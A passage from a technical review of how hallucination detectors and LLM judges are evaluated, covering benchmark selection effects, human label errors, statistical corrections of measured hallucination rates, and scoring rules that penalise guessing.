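Results also varied widely between datasets. Q² had a weighted F1 of 0.87 on HaluEval's questions and 0.40 on one of the Begin sets. Critic scored 0.83 on Begin replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations, but 0.49 on HaluEval's conversations. Critic comes from a project that corrected replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, so it may have learned patterns specific to that collection instead of a general way to recognize unfaithful replies.

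### Items chosen because they are hard

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) found much lower agreement on summaries by ten language models. The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo used as a judge, had a balanced accuracy of 58%. GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than chance, at 45%.

Bao and colleagues chose these summaries to make good use of the annotators' time, not at random. They first ran five detectors on summaries from Vectara's leaderboard and looked for passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten models' summaries. After removing passages that were noisy or needed specialist knowledge of sports, they had 66 passages and 660 summaries.

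Choosing test items because detectors disagree on them automatically lowers the detectors' scores. If two detectors disagree about a summary, one is right and the other is wrong, so their average accuracy on such items is exactly 50%, however accurate they are elsewhere. The effect is smaller with more detectors. Five detectors that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would average about 76% on the items where they are not unanimous.

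Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested many of the same methods on FaithBench and three other collections of summaries. These are some of the balanced accuracies when each evaluator judged a whole summary at once:

| Evaluator | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
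| o3-mini judge | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |

FaithBench used GPT-4o and HHEM-2.1-Open to help select its items, so we would expect those two to do badly on it. But o3-mini and MiniCheck, which were not used in the selection, also scored about 17 and 24 points lower on FaithBench than their averages on the other three collections. Summaries that one group of detectors disagrees on seem to be hard for other detectors too.

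HHEM-2.1-Open did much better on FaithBench, at 66.7%, when another model first split each summary into claims. On the other three collections, splitting lowered its average by about three points. The gain on FaithBench may therefore come partly from avoiding the selection effect, since Bao and colleagues had selected items using verdicts on whole summaries.

Tamber and colleagues also introduced FaithJudge, which gives an LLM judge examples of human annotations. To judge one summary in FaithBench, the model is given the other nine summaries of the same article, with the spans that annotators marked and their labels. With these examples, o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. The best result without them was 68.8%, also from o3-mini but with a different prompt from the one in the table. Among the other models, GPT-4o reached 79.5% with the examples, and a majority vote of three, including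 GPT-4o, reached 80.7%.

The examples show the judge which mistakes models tend to make about that article and how the annotators treat borderline cases. This works for a leaderboard, where every new model summarizes the same articles, but it would not work for a company checking summaries of new documents, because someone would first have to annotate several summaries of each document.

So neither 58% nor 84% measures a judge's accuracy on ordinary output. The 58% comes from items selected for their difficulty, and the 84% comes from similar items but with help that is rarely available in practice.

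### High agreement on narrow tasks

Agreement is much higher when the evaluator has a short, specific question to answer and a reference to compare with. *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan et al., 2026) tests models that answer questions about medical images. The model describes the image, recalls relevant medical knowledge, then combines the two. For example, it might describe bright fluid in a brain scan, recall that fluid is bright in T2-weighted MRI and dark in T1-weighted MRI, and conclude that the scan is T2-weighted.

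An LLM judge, Qwen3.5-27B, compares each stage with a reference version and decides whether it contains a hallucination. To test the judge, two people with medical backgrounds labeled a tenth of the benchmark:

| What they judged | Two people: agreement | Two people: kappa | Judge and person: agreement | Judge and person: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | 93.2% | 0.861 | 91.7% | 0.831 |
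| Medical knowledge | 91.5% | 0.822 | 89.7% | 0.785 |
| Reasoning | 91.0% | 0.820 | 90.3% | 0.805 |

The judge agreed with each annotator almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The reference makes judging much easier, because the judge can compare two descriptions instead of interpreting the scan.

Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, wrote the references, and the automatic checks covered only their format and whether they supported the known answer. A reference could misdescribe the image and still pass these checks. If people and the judge both relied on that reference, they could agree on a wrong label.

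The mix of items may also have raised kappa. The agreement and kappa for reasoning imply that chance agreement between the two people was about 50%, so at least one of them must have marked about half of the reasoning stages as hallucinated. In the main results, however, the judge flagged only 10% of reasoning stages, averaged over the eleven models. If people still agreed 91% of the time when 10% of items were hallucinated, kappa would be only about 0.5. Agreement might be higher on such a sample, since many clean items could be easy to label, but kappa might still be below 0.8.

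The evaluator in *TEA-Bench* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also has a restricted task. It is used on conversations in which a model offers emotional support and can look up information such as the weather or nearby places. It checks whether each place, time, event or outside condition in a reply can be traced to the user or to a tool's results. It ignores common-sense remarks and general advice, which would be much harder to label consistently. Sui and colleagues say human evaluation confirmed that their automatic measures are reliable. That finding would apply only to the kinds of facts the evaluator checks.

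### The share of hallucinated items

F1 scores are hard to compare across datasets with different shares of hallucinated items. Chen and colleagues, who created TRIVIA+, the collection with very long sources, tested a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge on four sets of answers based on supplied documents. We can calculate the share of hallucinated answers from the judge's precision, recall and accuracy. The last column is the published AUROC, which equals balanced accuracy when an evaluator gives only yes-or-no verdicts.

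| Dataset | Hallucinated answers | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 0.825 | 81.5% |
| RAGTruth | 18% | 0.617 | 82.5% |
| Dolly | 43% | 0.651 | 69.2% |
| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 0.694 | 76.6% |

The judge's F1 was far higher on HaluEval than on RAGTruth, but its balanced accuracy was slightly higher on RAGTruth. F1 was lower on RAGTruth because that dataset has a smaller share of hallucinated answers, which lowers the judge's precision.

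Chen and colleagues argue that hallucinations written on request are easier to detect than those that occur naturally. Their results support this for a detector they trained on each dataset, which had an AUROC of 0.999 on HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the hallucinations on request, compared with 0.871 on RAGTruth and 0.777 on TRIVIA+. The detector probably learned some pattern in the answers ChatGPT wrote for HaluEval. The untrained judge could not have learned that pattern in the same way, and its results do not show the same advantage on HaluEval.

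The share of hallucinations also complicates the paper's finding that every detector does much worse with long sources. These are the F1 scores on TRIVIA+ by length of source:

| Evaluator | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| Trained detector | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |

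People labeled 40% of the answers with short sources as hallucinated, but only 28% of those with long sources. This difference alone would lower the judge's F1 from about 0.73 to 0.64 if its recall and specificity were the same at every length. Its F1 actually fell by the same amount, from 0.71 to 0.62, so there is little evidence here that long sources made the judge less accurate. The other two detectors' F1 fell more than twice as much, so they probably did become less accurate.

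### Errors in the human labels

When an evaluator disagrees with a human label, the label may be wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for such cases in 14 benchmarks that ask whether a document supports a statement. They first removed statements that were impossible to verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation" with nothing to say what "this" refers to. They also removed those copied almost word for word from the document, then balanced the two labels. This left 1,749 examples, which they checked as follows:

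1. Four language models judged every example and explained their verdicts. In 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the original label.
2. Three LLM judges assessed the explanations for completeness, logic and faithfulness. Seo and colleagues kept an example only if all three approved, which left 344.
3. Two of the researchers examined each remaining example and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether the answer was debatable. This took about four minutes per example.

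Researchers found that 117 of the 344 labels they checked were wrong and 159 were ambiguous. The model had made a mistake in only the other 68 cases. About 16% of the 1,749 examples had a wrong or ambiguous label.

Annotators mislabeled supported statements as unsupported more often than the reverse. In one set of CNN summaries, the number of statements labeled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 after the corrections and removals. An annotator can easily miss the one sentence in a long article that supports a statement, and an evaluator that finds it will then appear to have missed a hallucination.

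In 38% of the ambiguous cases, the document left out something the annotator needed, such as a person's full name. Vague wording caused another 30%, and 20% depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that "United" and "Red Devils" could both mean Manchester United. Most of the rest involved numbers. If the clinic's report gave the number of patients as 4,213 and a summary said 4,200, annotators could reasonably disagree about whether the report supported the summary.

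Correcting the labels and removing ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the evaluators. These are the top five on the original labels, with their macro F1, which is the simple average of F1 for the two classes:

| Evaluator | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
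| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on R1's reasoning | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on R1's reasoning | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

The first result suggested that a small specialized model could beat o1, but in the second it was four points behind. The half-point gap between fourth and fifth place is too small to mean much.

The method for finding wrong labels may have favored the general language models, though. Seo and colleagues left the four models they used for the search out of the ranking, but models like them probably make similar judgments. If MiniCheck was right and all four models agreed with a wrong label, nobody reviewed the example and MiniCheck still lost credit. To compare the evaluators fairly, researchers would also need to review cases where only MiniCheck disagreed with the label, or a random sample of all the labels.

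The 6.7% of labels found to be wrong is therefore a minimum. But reviewers may have agreed too readily with persuasive explanations and so counted some correct labels as errors.

The same selection effect affects the ambiguous examples. o1 had a macro F1 of only 9.4 on them, far below random guessing, while MiniCheck had 30.9. Every ambiguous example came from a group in which a language model had already disagreed with the label, so another language model was likely to disagree too. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks also follow slightly different conventions for unclear cases.

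Giving examples of those conventions seems to help. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, eleven of the twelve general models they tested improved. Unlike FaithJudge's examples, these were the same for every document, so a developer could use them on new text.

### When annotators disagree

Long documents are hard for people as well as for evaluators. The sources in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 characters and run up to 94,000. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds and checked their work. At the end of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time.

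The researchers therefore collected several labels for each sentence. In the first round, two annotators labeled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more joined, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. Before the second round, the researchers removed the annotators with the weakest records. They then had three of the remaining annotators label each sentence and used the majority label. In cases with three independent votes, Fleiss' kappa was 0.46, well below the 0.73 that Song and colleagues reported for claims checked against search results.

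If three annotators are each right 77% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 87% of the time, so roughly one sentence label in eight would be wrong. Removing weaker annotators should have raised that accuracy, but shared mistakes would lower it. The annotators probably did share some mistakes, because when two of them agreed they were right 89% of the time, and with independent errors that figure would be at least 92%.

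A single wrong sentence label can also change the label of a whole answer. TRIVIA+ counts an answer as hallucinated if even one sentence is unsupported. In one example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg has two supported sentences and one that mentions more than 50,000 casualties. The source says only that the battle had the most casualties of the war, so the whole answer counts as hallucinated. If the annotators had overlooked that figure, the answer would have counted as supported.

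Some of the gap between the judge's 75% accuracy on TRIVIA+ and 100% must therefore come from the labels.

FaithBench's annotators were more specialized. Most of the 11 were experts in detecting hallucinations, and they used a tool that highlighted relevant sentences in the source, but their agreement in the first round was sometimes no better than chance. Agreement rose considerably after they discussed their differences, so the final figures overstate how often two experts working alone would agree.

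Bao and colleagues used two labels for borderline cases to allow for disagreement. "Benign" text is clearly absent from the source, but readers would accept it because it follows from common sense, logic or world knowledge. "Questionable" means that people may differ on whether the text is a hallucination. All other hallucinations are "unwanted". In the clinic example, "12% more" would be unwanted, while Buckinghamshire could be benign if the clinic really is there.

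Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on a scale similar to kappa's, was 0.748 for summaries that annotators called either consistent or unwanted. It fell to 0.58 when annotators had to separate consistent or benign summaries from questionable or unwanted ones. The borderline labels help readers see where annotators disagree, but they don't resolve the disagreement.

The measured hallucination rate depends on which of these labels researchers count. GPT-4o's rate on FaithBench is 39% if only unwanted hallucinations count, 52% with questionable ones added, and 66% with benign ones as well.

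It also affects the evaluator's score. When Bao and colleagues tested detectors, they counted questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as clean. Tamber and colleagues left both groups out. These are the verdicts of FaithJudge with o3-mini on all 750 summaries in their slightly larger version of the dataset:

| Human label | Judge: consistent | Judge: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 176 | 27 |
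| Benign | 50 | 34 |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 |
| Unwanted | 74 | 322 |

The published balanced accuracy of 84% is based on only the first and last rows. It drops to about 78% if we include the middle rows and treat them as Bao and colleagues did. Those rows contain the borderline summaries, which make up a fifth of the data and also occur in real output.

Benchmarks also differ on which verdict is correct. In an example from the TRIVIA+ guidelines, an answer calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, but the source mentions Docter without giving his job. Annotators may look up general terms but not facts about particular people, so they have to label this "not mentioned", which counts as unfaithful. In FaithBench, a true addition like this would probably be benign and count as clean.

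### The highest score the labels allow

A very good evaluator can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other, although agreement between annotators is sometimes treated as the upper limit. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of yes-or-no items correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 81% of items and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. An equally accurate evaluator, with errors independent of theirs, would also agree with each of them on 82% of items, while a perfect one would agree on 90%.

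To get above 90% agreement, an evaluator would have to repeat some of the annotator's mistakes, which a model trained on the annotator's labels could learn to do.

We can make a similar estimate for the examples Seo and colleagues examined. A perfect evaluator would disagree with the 117 wrong labels. If it also disagreed with half of the 159 ambiguous ones, its agreement with the original labels would be about 89%. Any wrong labels the researchers missed would lower this figure further.

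This limit matters more as evaluators improve. Most of the judges in these studies, including GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or early 2025. Later models probably make fewer mistakes, so wrong labels should account for a larger share of their disagreements with human annotators. Before concluding that a new judge has failed, researchers should have people review a sample of cases where it disagrees with the labels and some where it agrees.

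### Replacing people with another model

Many researchers train or test other evaluators on data labeled by an LLM judge. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this practice. They created three other sets of faulty labels, each with 15% errors. One adopted the labels of annotators who had disagreed with the majority, another used individual dissenting labels, and the third changed labels at random.

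Training on the faulty labels modestly lowered the detector's F1, from 0.663 with clean labels to between 0.631 and 0.643. Random errors lowered it about as much as the other errors did, although the paper's introduction singles out errors that depend on the item. Judges given only a few labeled examples in their prompts were barely affected.

For testing, the source of the labels mattered much more. Here is how a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge with three examples in its prompt appeared to perform on TRIVIA+ with each set:

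| Labels used to test the judge | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 0.692 | 73.8% |
| From annotators who disagreed with the majority | 0.682 | 71.6% |
| Individual dissenting labels | 0.636 | 68.4% |
| Random changes | 0.613 | 65.6% |
| From the same judge without the examples | 0.929 | 93.0% |

The judge looked somewhat worse than it was when the reference labels contained errors based on human disagreement or chance. It appeared to be 93% accurate when the labels came from another version of itself, even though each version disagreed with the human labels about a quarter of the time, because the two versions made mostly the same mistakes. A different model might share fewer of those mistakes, but finding out how many requires human labels.

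## What do evaluator errors do to a published hallucination rate?

A published hallucination rate is usually the share of outputs that an evaluator flagged. It equals the share that are actually hallucinated only if the evaluator's misses and false flags cancel out. These errors seldom cancel out when hallucinations are rare, because there are many more clean outputs to flag by mistake than hallucinated ones to miss.

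### From the true rate to the measured rate

Take the evaluator from the earlier precision example, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, and a model that hallucinates in 5% of its outputs. Only 32% of the flags are correct, and the 45 correct and 95 false flags per 1,000 outputs give a measured rate of 14%. The general formula is:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

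With this evaluator, even a model that never hallucinated would have a measured rate of 10%. The false flags also make improvements look smaller. If the developer halved the true rate to 2.5%, the measured rate would fall only from 14% to 12%.

This evaluator's errors cancel when the true hallucination rate is 50%, so it would barely distort rates near that level, such as HalluHard's averages without web search. It would underestimate rates above 50%. The rate at which errors cancel is different for other evaluators. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that catches 70% of incorrect answers and accepts 90% of correct ones. This judge overestimates true error rates below 25% and underestimates those above it.

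### Correcting the rate

If we know the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity, we can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

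The correction depends heavily on an accurate specificity. Suppose the developer assumes 0.90 but the real value is 0.88. The measured rate is then 15.9%, and the formula returns 7.4% instead of the true 5%. If the real value is 0.95, the measured rate is 9.25% and the formula returns an impossible −0.9%. Analysts normally report such results as zero.

A weak evaluator makes this worse because its denominator is smaller. This denominator, known as Youden's J, is 0 for an evaluator at chance and 1 for a perfect one. The best detector in the original FaithBench tests had a balanced accuracy of 58%, which corresponds to a J of 0.16, so dividing by J multiplies any error in the numerator by about six.

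In practice, developers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have labeled, so the corrected rate is uncertain even if the method is sound. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. For a hallucination rate, the variance behind it is:

variance = [m(1 − m)/n + r² × Se(1 − Se)/h + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/c] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here m is the measured rate on n outputs, r is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and h and c are the numbers of hallucinated and clean outputs in the labeled sample. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side of r (Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for limited samples). When hallucinations are rare, (1 − r)² is close to 1 and r² is tiny, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Most of the human labels should therefore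 go to clean outputs.

Lee and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each of 21 true rates, each with 1,000 test items and 200 labeled ones. Their corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few true rates near the crossing point.

### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference uses the human sample differently. The evaluator labels everything, people label a random sample, and the analyst shifts the evaluator's overall rate by the gap between the two on that sample:

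estimate = evaluator's rate on all outputs + (human rate − evaluator's rate) on the sample

Suppose the evaluator flags 14% of 10,000 outputs. In a random sample of 200, people find 12 hallucinated outputs (6%) and the evaluator flags 30 (15%). The corrected estimate is 14% + (6% − 15%) = 5%. This is below the human figure of 6% because the evaluator flagged a larger share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many hallucinations.

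A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to put on that suggestion. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it in this form:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (evaluator's rate on all outputs − evaluator's rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the evaluator. PPI++ uses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. For an evaluator with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 and a true rate of 5%, this λ is about 0.31, so the estimate in the example becomes 5.7%.

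We can compare the methods by calculating the approximate 95% margin each would give at a true rate of 5%, with 200 random human labels and 10,000 automatic ones:

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±3.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±5.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±4.3 points |
| PPI++, best λ | ±2.6 points |

Two of the three methods give worse estimates than the human labels alone, and the third is only slightly better. This evaluator makes too many mistakes to help much in estimating a rate as low as 5%. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, if sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 and the automatic sample is very large, the Rogan-Gladen correction beats using the same number of human labels alone only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 5%, sensitivity and specificity would both have to be at least about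 0.96.

Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Neither benchmark tests for hallucination, but the same calculation would apply to one that does.

One advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that its labeled sample need not have the same share of hallucinations as the outputs being measured. In many hallucination benchmarks, half the outputs are hallucinated. On such a set, people would flag 50%, and so would our evaluator, because the 10% of hallucinated outputs it misses would be offset by the 10% of correct outputs it wrongly flags. With no gap between the two rates, prediction-powered inference would leave the measured rate at 14%. Rogan-Gladen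 would still recover the true rate of 5%, provided the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity were the same on both sets.

### How a ranking can flip

If an evaluator has the same sensitivity and specificity on every system, its errors compress the differences between systems but do not change their order, apart from chance. The order can change when the evaluator treats two systems differently:

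| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 10% | 8% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Measured rate | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| Corrected, using the average specificity for both | 6.1% | 12.0% |

System B hallucinates less than System A but has a higher measured hallucination rate, because the evaluator wrongly flags 12% of B's clean outputs and only 5% of A's. Correcting both rates with the same specificity makes B look even worse, widening the gap from 4.7 points to 5.8. Recovering the true order requires a separate specificity for each system.

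In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) found that real evaluators vary in this way. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three MiniCheck models on 14 sets of human-labeled claims, 12 of which included output from several systems.

GPT-4 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had almost the same average balanced accuracy, 76.2% and 77.4%, but they often flagged different claims. On five of the 14 sets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either model were flagged by both. On ExpertQA, a set of expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo caught 53% of unsupported claims and passed 68% of supported ones, and MiniCheck's figures were nearly the reverse. At those rates, if 20% of a system's claims were unsupported, the measured rate would be about 36% with GPT-4 Turbo and 51% with MiniCheck.

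The direction of the error also varied by dataset. On summaries of broadcast interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated every system's error rate, by up to 12.9 points at the claim level and 29.8 points at the response level. Two smaller MiniCheck models overestimated the rates on the same summaries. On RAGTruth, the evaluators consistently overestimated error rates.

The size of the evaluator's error depended on the system being judged, and this is the most important finding for rankings. On RAGTruth's recent news articles, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the error rate by 7.3 points for small models but by 0.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Small models would therefore have looked 6.5 points further behind those two than they were.

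Writing style may be part of the reason. The evaluators often flagged supported claims that paraphrased the source heavily. In summaries and long answers, they also missed about half of the unsupported claims that shared most of their wording with the source. System B in the table above could be the one that writes in its own words.

Godbole and Jia also report that GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the human labels on 26% of system pairs and MiniCheck on 20%. They counted a disagreement when the evaluator found a statistically significant difference that the human labels didn't show, or missed one that they did. No evaluator reversed a difference that was significant in the human labels. But each dataset had at most six systems, often of similar quality, so there were few chances to see a reversal.

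### Correction in practice

Godbole and Jia then tried to repair MiniCheck's rates on RAGTruth. They used human labels from one system to set the correction and applied it to the other five. One method was the Rogan-Gladen formula, which they call adjusted counts. Another was to move the evaluator's threshold until its rate matched the human rate on the first system. The table shows the average error that remained, in percentage points:

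| RAGTruth subset | No correction | Rogan-Gladen | Matched threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction made the rates less accurate on three of the four subsets. It did worst when it was set using the system with the fewest errors, because that system supplied too few unsupported claims to estimate the evaluator's sensitivity. In that case, the average error on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries was 65.6 points.

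The matched threshold helped on all four subsets. It makes misses and false flags cancel on the first system, so it should work best for systems with hallucination rates similar to that system's and could fail for one that hallucinates much less. Choosing the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, as developers often do, increased the average error on every subset.

Fiedler reports a more extreme failure. Two LLM judges graded answers to biology exam questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, these were the estimates of Gemma's lead:

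| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared values | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate values | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction more than doubled the raw error and produced an interval that lay entirely on the side of the wrong model. This failure was foreseeable, because the judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. On math questions, the two models were almost tied and the difference in J was small enough to be chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind with both judges. Checking J can therefore reveal some bad corrections, but it can miss others.

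Fiedler therefore recommends that anyone publishing a judge's results should report:

- whether the rate is raw or corrected, and by which method;
- how many human labels the correction used, and whether it used the same ones for every model;
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with confidence intervals;
- for comparisons, the difference in J between models, also with an interval;
- which sources of randomness the main confidence interval covers.

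An ordinary confidence interval accounts for the choice of test questions but not for evaluator errors. If the true hallucination rate were 5% and evaluator errors raised the measured rate to 14%, the 95% interval from 10,000 outputs would run from about 13.3% to 14.7% and exclude the true rate. Collecting more outputs would narrow the interval without moving it toward 5%.

### Choosing the denominator

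Even with a perfect evaluator, the hallucination rate depends on which questions are in the denominator. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly and abstains on 40, it hallucinates on 10% of all questions, 16.7% of those it attempts and 20% of those it does not answer correctly. Now suppose an updated version correctly answers 20 of the questions the model had declined, and nothing else changes. The rate over all questions stays at 10% and the rate over attempted questions falls to 12.5%, but the rate over questions not answered correctly rises to 33%, even though the number of wrong answers is the same.

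AA-Omniscience uses the third denominator. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also has a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

In version 1.1, launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. We can work out the other figures approximately, counting only correct and incorrect answers as attempts:

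| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59% | 68% |
| Incorrect, as a share of all questions | 5% | 22% |
| Incorrect, as a share of attempts | 7% | 24% |
| Incorrect, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 11% | 69% |

Gemini does better on all three rates, but by very different amounts. About three-quarters of Fable's attempts are correct, but someone who read only the last row might think that it usually gives false answers.

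The lowest hallucination rate, 4%, belongs to another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Its accuracy must be below 50%, or it would be among the top three on net score. In June 2026, on the older version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1%. A model that small knows few of the answers, so it must have declined nearly every question it could not answer. Declining is good behavior, but it does not make the model a useful source of facts.

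A model can have a low rate on this measure even when most of its answers are wrong. When Jackson and colleagues introduced the benchmark, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly, more than it answered correctly.

A different weakness of the net score is that a model that declined every question would get 0, which would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models at launch. The leaders now score far above 0, so declining every question would no longer put a model near the top. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell even though the models hadn't changed.

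Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in its Intelligence Index. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, version 5.0 gives a weight of 10% to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. If the index simply adds these weighted percentages, Fable gets about 8.4 points from them. If it correctly answered every question it currently declines or answers only partly, and its wrong answers stayed the same, its accuracy would rise to 78%, but its hallucination rate would rise to 100% and it would get only 7.8 points. A hallucination rate calculated over all questions asked would stay the same, so the extra correct answers would raise its score.

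### Scores that reward guessing

The choice of score also influences what developers build. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading abstentions as errors rewards guessing. If a model is only 5% sure of an answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.05 points, while declining scores zero. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that WildBench's instructions seem to rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with minor hallucinations.

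This is why Kalai and colleagues think new hallucination benchmarks won't be enough. A developer whose model declines more often may do well on one specialized test but lose ground on all the others. They want the main benchmarks to change their scoring instead. A correct answer would earn 1, an abstention 0 and an error −L, where L is a penalty stated in the question. A model with a probability p of being right expects:

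expected score = p − L × (1 − p)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0, answering has a positive expected score only if the probability of being correct, p, is greater than L / (1 + L). Answering is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence with a penalty of 1, above 75% with a penalty of 3 and above 90% with a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the model would be instructed to make its best guess.

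Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams. The new part is what Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, in which the prompt states the penalty so that the model can adjust. They tested it on SimpleQA with four models and a simple safeguard. The model answered each question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. These are the average scores:

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | With safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | With safeguard |
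|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in every model but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the scoring included a stated penalty, the safeguard raised every score.

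The experiment supports penalties more clearly than it supports announcing them. When Kalai and colleagues applied the same penalty without mentioning it in the prompt, the safeguard raised all four scores by at least as much as it did with the penalty announced. GPT-5's score, for example, rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Announcing the penalty mainly helped models without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score, for instance, from 0.05 to 0.18.

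Kalai and colleagues also say that the safeguard helped when the stated penalty was zero, but they used a different procedure there, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained. That result shows that a second attempt can improve accuracy, but it doesn't test the effect of abstaining.

The models also struggled to adjust to the stated penalty. They abstained more as it rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. Stating the penalty in a prompt does not give a model an accurate sense of its own confidence, but training might. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining during training could significantly reduce incorrect answers without severely hurting performance, especially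 in larger models.

### Objections to penalties

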